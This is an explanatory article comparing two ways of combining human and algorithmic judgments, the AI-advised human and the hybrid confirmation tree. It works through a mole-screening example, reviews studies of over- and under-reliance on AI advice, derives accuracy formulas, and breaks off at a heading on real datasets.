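# Algorithmic advice and agreement rules: two ways to combine human and AI decisions

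## What are the two arrangements, and what does each ask of people?

Professionals often face questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous, a video is fake, or a prisoner will offend again after release. Algorithms now answer many of these questions about as accurately as trained people, and some more accurately. Hospitals and courts still want a person involved, and sometimes the law requires one, so they need a rule for combining the person's answer and the algorithm's into one decision. The usual rule is the advisor arrangement, in which the algorithm recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. In an agreement-based system, a person and an algorithm judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, there is a further step, which in the simplest version is asking a second person.

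Suppose a patient has a dark mole on the shoulder, which has to be removed if it is malignant but can stay if it is benign. A dermatologist has a magnified photograph of the mole, and the clinic owns software trained on thousands of labelled photographs of the same kind.

Under the advisor arrangement, the software processes the photograph and displays "malignant", perhaps with a confidence of 85%. The dermatologist looks at the mole, gives the recommendation as much weight as seems right, and makes the clinic's decision, whatever the software displayed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls this "AI-advised human decision making" and includes a further step, in which the person sees the outcome and, over many cases, can learn when to trust the recommendations. With moles, the dermatologist gets a laboratory report on those removed but may never find out for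 certain whether one left in place was malignant.

In the agreement-based version, the dermatologist studies the photograph without seeing a recommendation and records "benign". The software, which has no access to that answer, returns "malignant". If both answers had been "benign", the patient would have gone home without anyone else looking at the photograph. Since they differ, a second dermatologist examines it and breaks the tie. Only two answers are possible, so the second dermatologist must agree with either the first or the software, and that decision closes the case. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give this procedure the name in their title (HCT for short) and point out that at least one person has approved the final answer in every case. Other agreement-based systems replace the single tie-breaker with something more elaborate, such as a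 panel. In medical screening, the step that settles a disagreement is called arbitration.

### Advice before or after a first answer

The advisor arrangement comes in two forms, and the difference matters for interpreting the experiments. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) built both for 19 veterinary radiologists looking for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. In the one-step workflow, the software's estimates appeared together with the X-ray. In the two-step workflow, the estimates stayed hidden until the radiologist entered a provisional diagnosis and clicked a button. The radiologist could then revise the diagnosis.

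Other researchers use different names for the same pair. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first", and *Thinking Twice* (2026) uses "concurrent" and "sequential". Psychologists had an earlier version of the two-step form, called the Judge-Advisor System. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages, in which the person makes a first prediction, receives the advice, and makes a final prediction. The first prediction is an unaided judgment, meaning an answer the person gives before, or without, seeing the algorithm's.

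The two-step form also records whether people changed their answers after seeing the advice. If the dermatologist wrote "benign", saw "malignant" and changed the answer, anyone can see that the advice caused the change. The one-step form records only the final answer, so a dermatologist who agrees with the software may have followed it or may have thought so all along. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled older experiments of both forms. In one, dermatologists rated skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, saw the advice, and rated them again, so each change of mind was visible. In another, people sorted beer and book reviews into positive and negative with the advice on screen from the start, and how often they followed it could only be estimated by comparing them with a separate group who saw no advice.

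Until the advice appears, the first dermatologist follows the same procedure in the two-step form and the HCT. If the dermatologist has written "benign" and the AI disagrees, the same dermatologist decides whether "benign" was a mistake in the two-step form, whereas someone else decides in the HCT.

### Judging the advice, or judging the mole

That difference changes which skill the arrangement depends on. A dermatologist who thinks "benign" and then reads "malignant" should switch if the software is right and hold firm if it is wrong, but nothing on the screen shows whether it is right. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. To avoid both, the dermatologist has to use indirect signs: how sure the first impression felt, how confident the software was, and whether the software tends to fail on this sort of photograph. Campagner,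 Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, connect this ability to what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, the capacity to track how reliable one's own judgment and outside sources are. This ability is distinct from diagnostic skill, so an excellent diagnostician may have very little idea of when the software is wrong.

Under the HCT, nobody has to evaluate advice, but, as Berger and colleagues argue in *Beyond AI advice*, people do have to be good at solving the problem on their own. A tie-breaker who can't tell malignant moles from benign ones will settle disagreements more or less at random, however good their judgment about software.

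The HCT also discards information. It compares only the answers themselves, so the software's 85% and the dermatologist's doubts do not affect the outcome. In the advisor arrangement, a person who knows how can use both.

### Accuracy and its parts

Suppose the clinic's dermatologists, working alone, judge 70 of every 100 moles correctly, and the software judges 80 correctly. Accuracy is the share of all cases judged correctly, so the dermatologists' accuracy is 70% and the software's is 80%.

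Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake that patients would want to distinguish: missed cancers and needless removals. Suppose 50 of the 100 moles are malignant. A dermatologist who flags 35 of the malignant moles and clears 35 of the benign ones has an accuracy of 70%. Sensitivity, the share of malignant moles flagged, is also 70%, as is specificity, the share of benign moles cleared. A more nervous colleague who flags 45 malignant moles and clears only 25 benign ones has the same accuracy, but a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%. The first dermatologist misses 15 cancers and orders 15 needless removals, while the second misses 5 and orders 25. According to Feinstein, Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947 as indexes of how well a diagnostic test works.

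The split matters most when the disease is rare. If one mole in 100 is malignant, a dermatologist who calls every mole benign is 99% accurate and has a sensitivity of zero.

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together are more accurate than either alone. If dermatologists are 70% accurate and software is 80% accurate, a combined accuracy of 84% would qualify. At 77%, the software would have helped the dermatologists, but the clinic would get more accurate decisions from the software alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" for any improvement on the unaided person, "impairment" for the opposite, and "complementarity" for outperforming both the person and the algorithm. Campagner and colleagues call the last one "synergy" and define it the same way. A report that AI "improved decisions" could mean either augmentation or complementarity,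 and augmentation is much easier to achieve whenever the algorithm is more accurate than the person.

### Two meanings of independence

An agreement-based system promises independent judgments, and the word covers two quite different things.

Independence of procedure means that each party gives an answer without access to the other's. A clinic can arrange this by hiding the software's output until the dermatologist has finished and keeping the dermatologist's answer out of the software's input.

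Independence of errors is a statistical property, and no clinic can arrange it by hiding a screen. It means that the person's mistakes and the algorithm's mistakes fall on cases without regard to each other. Campagner and colleagues write the condition in terms of the true state of the case, X, the human answer, H, and the algorithm's answer, A:

Pr(H, A | X) = Pr(H | X) × Pr(A | X)

Errors are independent if, once we know whether a mole is malignant, knowing the dermatologist's answer doesn't help predict the software's. The dermatologist is wrong on 30 of the clinic's 100 moles, missing 15 cancers and raising 15 false alarms. If errors are independent and the software, like the dermatologist, is equally accurate on malignant and benign moles, it is also wrong on a fifth of those 15 missed cancers and a fifth of those 15 false alarms, or 3 of each. The two therefore have 6 shared errors,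 meaning moles on which both give the same wrong answer.

With the same accuracies, the number of shared errors could range from 0 to 20, depending on how many of the software's 20 mistakes fall on moles that the dermatologist also gets wrong. Error correlation is the degree to which two judges err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies imply, so more than 6 shared errors here would mean a positive correlation. An agreement rule cannot detect a shared error, because the case is closed when the two answers match.

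Campagner and colleagues describe their condition as an idealized setting where neither side has access to the other's output. This somewhat conflates the two meanings. Hiding the answers prevents the person from copying the machine, but other sources of correlation remain. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues note that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. The same can be true of a person and an algorithm. A blurred photograph or an early melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole may mislead both, and software trained on dermatologists' labels could have learned some of their mistakes.

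### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics behind agreement rules goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out when a majority vote can be trusted. If voters err independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less likely when each is more likely to be wrong. Berger and colleagues describe the HCT as a majority vote among three voters, taken in sequence, with a machine voting second. If the first two votes match, they already form a majority, so the procedure can stop without a third vote.

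Medicine arrived at a similar arrangement through practice. By the late 1950s, studies had shown that radiologists contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, so researchers proposed that a second reader independently review each X-ray. Double reading has since become routine in some screening programmes. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* describes a Japanese programme in which two physicians, at least one an expert reader, interpreted every chest X-ray. In breast screening, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. The two readings are not always independent, however. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, earlier European guidance recommended that the second radiologist not see the first one's decision, but the later edition kept that recommendation only for research studies.

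Confirmation trees have only recently included an algorithm. Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation trees*, proposed the procedure for a human expert, an artificial agent and a second expert, and applied it to skin lesions. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *In search for complementarity*, called it the "hybrid" confirmation tree, which distinguishes it from the human-only version.

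The debate behind the advisor arrangement goes back further. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians or statistical formulas predict better from facts about a patient or a prisoner. Researchers had been comparing the two since at least 1928, when the sociologist Burgess predicted the success of 3,000 parolees by counting favourable facts from a list of 21, and three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, rejected the common reply that the controversy was needless because good practitioners use both methods. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that the applicant will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject, so people who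 use both methods still have to say what happens when the two conflict.

Meehl's favourite example of when to ignore a formula shows how differently the two arrangements work. A formula may predict with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Suppose the patient with the dark mole mentions hitting that shoulder on a door last week, and the dermatologist realises that the spot is dried blood. If the software only advises, the dermatologist overrules its "malignant" classification and the decision is final. In an HCT, the dermatologist answers "benign", the software classifies the spot as "malignant", and the case goes to a colleague who may have only the photograph. The clinic could tell the colleague about the door without revealing the first dermatologist's answer, but somebody has to think of doing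 so.

Dermatologists can also convince themselves that a case is an exception to the software's answer when it isn't. An advisor arrangement lets a mistaken exception through as easily as a sound one, while an HCT sends either kind to a second dermatologist, who has no earlier answer to defend. A person settles the disagreement in both arrangements, so the clinic must choose between trusting one dermatologist who has seen the software's answer and paying for the time of a second who hasn't.

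## How well do people decide when an algorithm advises them?

People who get advice from an algorithm usually decide better than people who work alone. On average, though, they do worse than the better of the person alone and the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports both results from a pooled analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses differences between average scores in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that very different tasks can be compared. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after input from the algorithm, so these figures mostly describe algorithmic advice.

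The averages cover 370 widely varying effect sizes, and the results depend heavily on whether people or the algorithm performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the algorithm did, the combination performed worse than the algorithm, with an effect size of -0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with advice, so they would have done better by always copying the AI. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with advice, showing complementarity by a wide margin over both people and the AI alone.

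Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the algorithm is wrong. Stubbornness would produce some of the same pattern, because people who keep most of their first answers stay close to their own accuracy, which does little harm if they are more accurate than the algorithm. But stubbornness can't explain how the bird-watchers improved from 81% to 90%, since they had to correct wrong answers without giving up many right ones.

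In the mole clinic, the less promising case, the software is right on 80% of moles and the dermatologists on 70%. If their errors are independent, the two agree on 62 of 100 moles, 56 of them correctly. Of the 38 disagreements, the software is right on 24 and the dermatologist on 14. If the dermatologist reconsiders only when the software disagrees, always accepting its advice yields 80 correct answers, never accepting it yields 70, and deciding by coin toss yields about 75. To beat the software, the dermatologist needs some skill at telling which of the 38 disagreements it has right. A dermatologist who accepts the correct advice on 18 of the 24 moles loses 6 correct answers, and must reject the wrong advice on at least 7 of the other 14 to do better than the software alone.

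### Newer AI, same gap

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination fell 0.35 short (0.18 to 0.52) of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

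AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second meta-analysis. A model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size, but the human checks were small and done by the authors themselves. The outcomes also include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, which is a bigger limitation for this report. Still, the two meta-analyses share almost no studies, and their results agree in direction.

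Reviews of this literature can be much more positive, usually because they compare people with AI to people without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) counts positive findings in 121 of 140 reports on that basis, and some of those findings concern efficiency or whether users liked the system. Reviews that look for complementarity seldom find it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 clinical studies, concludes that teams rarely achieve it in full. Outside medicine, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI advice did not outperform the AI in any of them.

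### Ignoring good advice and following bad

People advised by a good algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone if they prefer their own first answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. About half worked without AI. The others answered, saw a suggestion from the language model GPT-5, and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Doctors without AI were correct 37.2% of the time, doctors with AI 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

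The missing 20 points come mostly from under-reliance. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong first answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. There was little sign of over-reliance, with only one of 69 correct first answers changed to a wrong one after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers, including any that GPT-5 agreed with, so we can't tell from this how often doctors resist wrong advice. Bentegeac and colleagues connect the missed corrections to interviews in which physicians described filtering AI output through the reasoning they already had, which is a poor filter if that reasoning led to the wrong diagnosis.

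Radiologists have shown the opposite tendency, called automation bias, in which people accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to grade 15 mammograms, one grade per breast, on the standard five-point scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, but the radiologists believed they came from a real AI. The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

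These radiologists also rejected some suggestions, and they were wrong 70% of the time when they did. Their overall accuracy was 64%, below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every suggestion. The group therefore relied on the algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others, all within a single sitting.

The drop from 78% to 28% probably overstates the effect of bad advice, because every radiologist saw the wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts, which may have been harder to grade anyway. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing for each physician which two of eight chest X-rays came with wrong advice. The 138 radiologists still did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine did about 38% better. Since nobody worked without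 advice, we can't tell how much of the gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting.

Human experts had written all of that advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse but were no better at avoiding its errors, which suggests that the problem is broader than trust in machines. Gaube and colleagues propose anchoring as an explanation: physicians focus on the first diagnosis they see and then look for features that fit it. The kidney specialists, who wrote down their own answers before seeing any advice, may have been anchored on those answers.

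Physicians varied a lot in how well they handled wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists misread both X-rays that came with wrong advice and another 28% got both right, though some of that spread must be luck because each person had only two such cases. Experience seems to help, but even experienced readers do much worse when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

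### Learning when the algorithm is wrong

People may use advice badly because most experiments give them no chance to learn how. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, had no practice and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on the right answers. Human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), but neither effect is clearly different from zero.

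In the three studies where researchers could follow participants case by case, people learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the task gave them informative signals. This evidence is suggestive at best, because no study in the set varied feedback while holding everything else fixed.

If feedback does matter, many workplaces will resemble the discouraging experiments more than the encouraging ones. At the mole clinic, laboratory reports cover only the moles removed, so a dermatologist can learn a lot about the software's false alarms but very little about the cancers it misses.

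### The endoscopists

The best-known favourable result comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors must decide whether a growth in the bowel is an adenoma, the kind that can turn into cancer. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 21 endoscopists from five countries the same 504 videos twice, at least two weeks apart. The first time, the software only drew a box around the growth. The second time, it also classified the growth. Laboratory examination of the tissue established the correct diagnoses.

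Endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the software's advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds that an endoscopist was right by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. The net effect was positive because correct advice had the larger effect and was much more common.

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists with AI advice outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone. The evidence for the first comparison is solid, except that everyone did the session with advice second and may have benefited from practice. The second comparison depends on how one scores the software, which sometimes gave no clear answer. With advice, the endoscopists were 80.2% accurate. The software, as the endoscopists read its output, was 84.9% accurate on the growths where it gave a clear answer, and 72.9% accurate if every "uncertain" counts as an error.

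The software's lower figure is the fairer comparison in one respect, because the endoscopists' own "uncertain" answers also counted as errors. But this rule lowers the software's score much more, because endoscopists answered "uncertain" on only about 2% of the videos. If a coin flip settled every uncertain case for both sides, the advised endoscopists would score about 81% and the software about 80%. When a program reads the software's output instead of the endoscopists doing so, the software scores about 82%. It's fairer to call this a tie than a win for the team, although in most experiments the team does worse than tie.

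The endoscopists had a cue to the software's confidence that the radiologists lacked. The software reclassified the growth continuously as the video played, so its answer could hold steady, flicker or disappear. The endoscopists saw no confidence score, but they used the flickering to judge the software's confidence, and they did it well. When they judged its confidence to be very high, the software was right 91% of the time, compared with 67% when they judged it very low. When they disagreed with the software, they switched to its answer 89% of the time if they judged its confidence very high and 28% of the time if they judged it very low.

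They also had some sense of when they were likely to be right. Without advice, their accuracy was 64% when their confidence was very low and 85% when it was very high, and they kept their confident answers more often. They did not need to understand how the software worked to do any of this.

The less experienced half gained most, ending up about as accurate as unaided experts. Experts were worse at resisting wrong advice, apparently because they were more willing to accept an incorrect diagnosis of adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues think this is prudent because missing an adenoma is the more dangerous mistake, but both mistakes count equally when accuracy is measured by the number of correct answers.

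### What the person knows and the algorithm doesn't

In nearly all of these experiments, the person and the algorithm look at the same image or text. That removes one of the main reasons for letting a person overrule an algorithm, which is that the person may know a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't have.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for such knowledge at Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk of dropping out and advisors decide how to respond. A randomised trial had assigned 520 students to five specially trained advisors who worked with the alerts, and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the first group's graduation rate was 7% higher. The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 listed interventions they used in each, such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to a careers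 counsellor.

The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data an algorithm could have used. For five interventions, whether a student received the intervention was still related to how the student later did. From this, the researchers estimate that advisors plausibly used information the algorithm lacked to target about two-thirds of their interventions. The advisors often mentioned money trouble, career plans and circumstances at home in their notes, which fits this reading.

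This is plausible but not proven. An intervention that helps students would be related to their later results even if advisors assigned it at random, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't settle the question. The trial also compared two whole advising programmes, so it doesn't show how the alerts would have done without the advisors' discretion. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to see a significant benefit. The study does give fairly good evidence that advisors learn relevant things in meetings that aren't recorded in the database. A laboratory experiment in which people and the algorithm see the same photographs will understate what people with such extra information can add.

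### Advice from language models

A language model can name any diagnosis and argue for it, unlike software that returns only "malignant" and a percentage. The first well-known trial of such advice had disappointing results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources with physicians who had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians took part, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

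GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors have done better with AI in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT that commented on where its assessment agreed with the clinician's and where it differed. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with their usual resources and 82% or 85% with this system, depending on whether they or the AI gave an assessment first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the clinicians who used it.

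Training may matter as well. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, enrolled 60 physicians who had first taken a course on AI. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, the physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, the largest gain in any of these trials. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the training contributed. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o also produced a significant improvement among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

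Language models help doctors, but in the trials that also tested the model alone, the model alone scored highest. The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that the gap between the model alone and doctors who use it will grow as models improve, because the advice doctors reject will more often be correct.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts and there is one right diagnosis. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 studies, but by Bentegeac and colleagues' account only 19 of those using real-world data were randomised trials. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool diagnostic accuracy from only two studies up to June 2025. They estimated that clinicians with a model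 were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is consistent with either a large drop or a large gain in accuracy.

Behaviour with real patients may also differ. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan before seeing a language model's feedback. They then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, so they don't seem to have been very attached to their first answers.

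### Explanations, confidence scores and answering first

Explaining the algorithm's advice made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, though it might be expected to help people tell good advice from bad. In the mammography pilot, some radiologists could open a coloured map of the suspicious areas, and some could also see which features of the case had supposedly driven the suggestion. They opened the map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but made no fewer errors. Showing some radiologists videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both made no difference either.

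*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved the accuracy of physicians who weren't radiologists by 5.66%. Radiologists gained a non-significant 3.41%. But all the advice in this experiment was correct. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive would improve accuracy in such a test, but could reduce it when the advice was wrong.

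Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no advice, or with advice from GPT-4 in the form of a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The study did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the advice. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. The bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

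Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Their figures on wrong advice don't fit that conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the bare answer and 80% with the list. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it just answered. Reasoning still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusts for this. Another analysis, restricted to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, found no significant effect, although it also excludes the cases where advice could have mattered most.

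Whether explanations help might depend on feedback. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers and found that conditions with explanations but no feedback did 0.31 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, whereas conditions with both did 0.30 better. The second figure rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Still, it makes sense that people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can recognise a bad one.

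Confidence scores have a similar record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, yet the endoscopists did well by inferring confidence from the software's behaviour, probably because its output changed more often when it was wrong. Reverberi and colleagues warn that a confidence display unrelated to accuracy could mislead the doctor. For the mole clinic, the "85%" is worth showing only if the software is right more often at 85% than at 60%.

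There is only weak evidence for the remaining remedy, which is to make people answer before they see the advice so that they don't anchor on it. Everett and colleagues tested both orders and found no significant difference. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did. Across its 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* finds larger benefits when clinicians see the case and the advice together. One possible explanation is that people defend an answer once they have committed to it, as many of the kidney specialists did.

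In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group got 25.4% of cases right before seeing any suggestion, compared with 37.2% for doctors in the group without AI, even though the groups were randomly assigned and had similar recorded characteristics. The difference may have been due to chance, or the doctors who knew they would get help may have put less effort into their first answers.

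## How does an agreement rule reach a decision, and how accurate can it be?

An advised person's accuracy is hard to predict because it depends heavily on which advice they accept. The HCT is easier to analyse because nobody sees any advice. If errors are independent, the people's accuracy (pH) and the algorithm's accuracy (pA) are enough to calculate how often the HCT will be right and how many people it will need.

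Because a second dermatologist settles any disagreement between the first and the software, the final answer can be right in three ways:

- The first dermatologist and the software are both right: pH × pA.
- The first dermatologist is right, the software is wrong, and the tie-breaker is right: pH × (1 − pA) × pH.
- The first dermatologist is wrong, the software is right, and the tie-breaker is right: (1 − pH) × pA × pH.

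In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues add these up to get the accuracy of the whole procedure, assuming that everyone is equally skilled:

HCT accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)pH + (1 − pH)pA·pH

If dermatologists are right 70% of the time and the software 80%, the agreement rule's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. The first dermatologist and the software disagree on 38 of every 100 moles. The tie-breaker, who knows nothing about the software, gets 70% of these right, or about 27. An advised dermatologist would have to get 24 of those 38 right to match the software's accuracy.

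The first dermatologist reads every mole and the second reads only the disputed ones, so the expected number of people per case is:

People per case = 2 − [pH·pA + (1 − pH)(1 − pA)]

The part in brackets is the chance that the first dermatologist and the software agree, in which case the clinic doesn't need a second reading. Here it is 0.62, so the clinic needs 1.38 dermatologists per mole on average.

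Whether this is good value depends on what the clinic would otherwise do. If one dermatologist now reads each mole, the clinic pays for 38 more readings per 100 moles and gets 12.6 more correct answers. If the clinic could use the software alone, it would pay for 138 readings to get 2.6 more correct answers.

### Replacing a dermatologist with software

The clinic could also do without software and take a majority vote among three dermatologists, calling the third only when the first two disagree. The same reasoning gives:

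Majority accuracy = pH² + 2pH²(1 − pH)

People per case = 3 − [pH² + (1 − pH)²]

For the clinic, this gives 78.4% accuracy with 2.42 dermatologists per mole. The HCT is 4.2 percentage points more accurate and needs 43% fewer readings.

The 4.2 points come from the moles on which two dermatologists would disagree. The HCT makes the same decisions as a rule in which two dermatologists read every mole and the software only settles their disagreements, since two votes out of three win regardless of order. The two dermatologists agree on 58 of 100 moles, and the software can't change those decisions. On the other 42, the software decides and is right 80% of the time. A third dermatologist would be right 70% of the time, which is 4.2 fewer correct decisions per 100 moles.

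If errors are independent, the HCT is more accurate than the majority vote when the algorithm is more accurate than the people, and less accurate when the algorithm is less accurate than they are. If the algorithm and the people are equally accurate, so are the two procedures, but the HCT needs one fewer person per case.

### When the algorithm should work alone

The HCT's answer differs from the software's only when two dermatologists outvote the software. At the clinic this happens on 17 moles in 100. The dermatologists are right on 9.8 of them and wrong on 7.2, so the HCT is 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the software.

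Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this for any rule that lets a shared answer stand. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person, the combination outperforms both if, and only if, the algorithm is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision sides with the person against it. They call this condition "Human Correction". It also applies to the advisor arrangement, as long as people keep their answer when the advice agrees with it. An advised person decides alone whether to overrule the algorithm, whereas in the HCT two people must separately reach the same answer to overrule it.

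When two dermatologists agree, they are right on 49 moles out of 58, or 84.5%. If the software is more accurate than that, outvoting it causes more errors than it corrects. With 90% accurate software, the HCT would improve to 86.8%, but the software alone would be better. Even with perfect software, the HCT would reach only 91%, because the dermatologists would still agree on the wrong answer for 9 moles in 100. With dermatologists at 70%, the HCT is the best of the three options only if the software's accuracy is between 70% and about 84%.

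A better tie-breaker raises that limit. If the first dermatologist is still 70% accurate but a senior colleague who is 90% accurate breaks the ties, the HCT with the original software reaches 90.2%. That is about as good as having the senior colleague read every mole, but it takes only 38% as much of the senior colleague's time.

A poor tie-breaker has the opposite effect. In one dataset from *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger and colleagues, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They were right 51.1% of the time, and the algorithm was right 87% of the time. With those accuracies, the formula gives an HCT accuracy of about 70%, because the people would overrule many of the algorithm's correct decisions.

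### What independence contributes

All these figures assume independent errors, and they can be badly wrong if that assumption fails. With the dermatologists still at 70% and the software at 80%, the HCT's accuracy can range from 60% to 100%, depending on how their errors overlap. If no two of them are ever wrong about the same mole, the HCT makes no mistakes. If their errors always come in pairs, two of the three are wrong on 40 of every 100 moles, and the HCT is 60% accurate, worse than any of its members.

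Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this problem affects far more than majority votes. They assume that each judge gives calibrated probabilities, so that of the moles a judge calls 70% likely to be malignant, 70% are. Even then, any fixed rule for combining the probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it practically always follows the same judge. The rule can safely depart from that judge only when another judge is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong.

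The theorem shows that the HCT could fail, but not that it usually does. It also shows that knowing each party's accuracy isn't enough to choose a rule. The clinic also needs either a reason to believe that the errors are fairly independent or records of how they overlap. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee such independence between people and algorithms, so it matters how the HCT performs on real answers.

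### Six sets of real judgments

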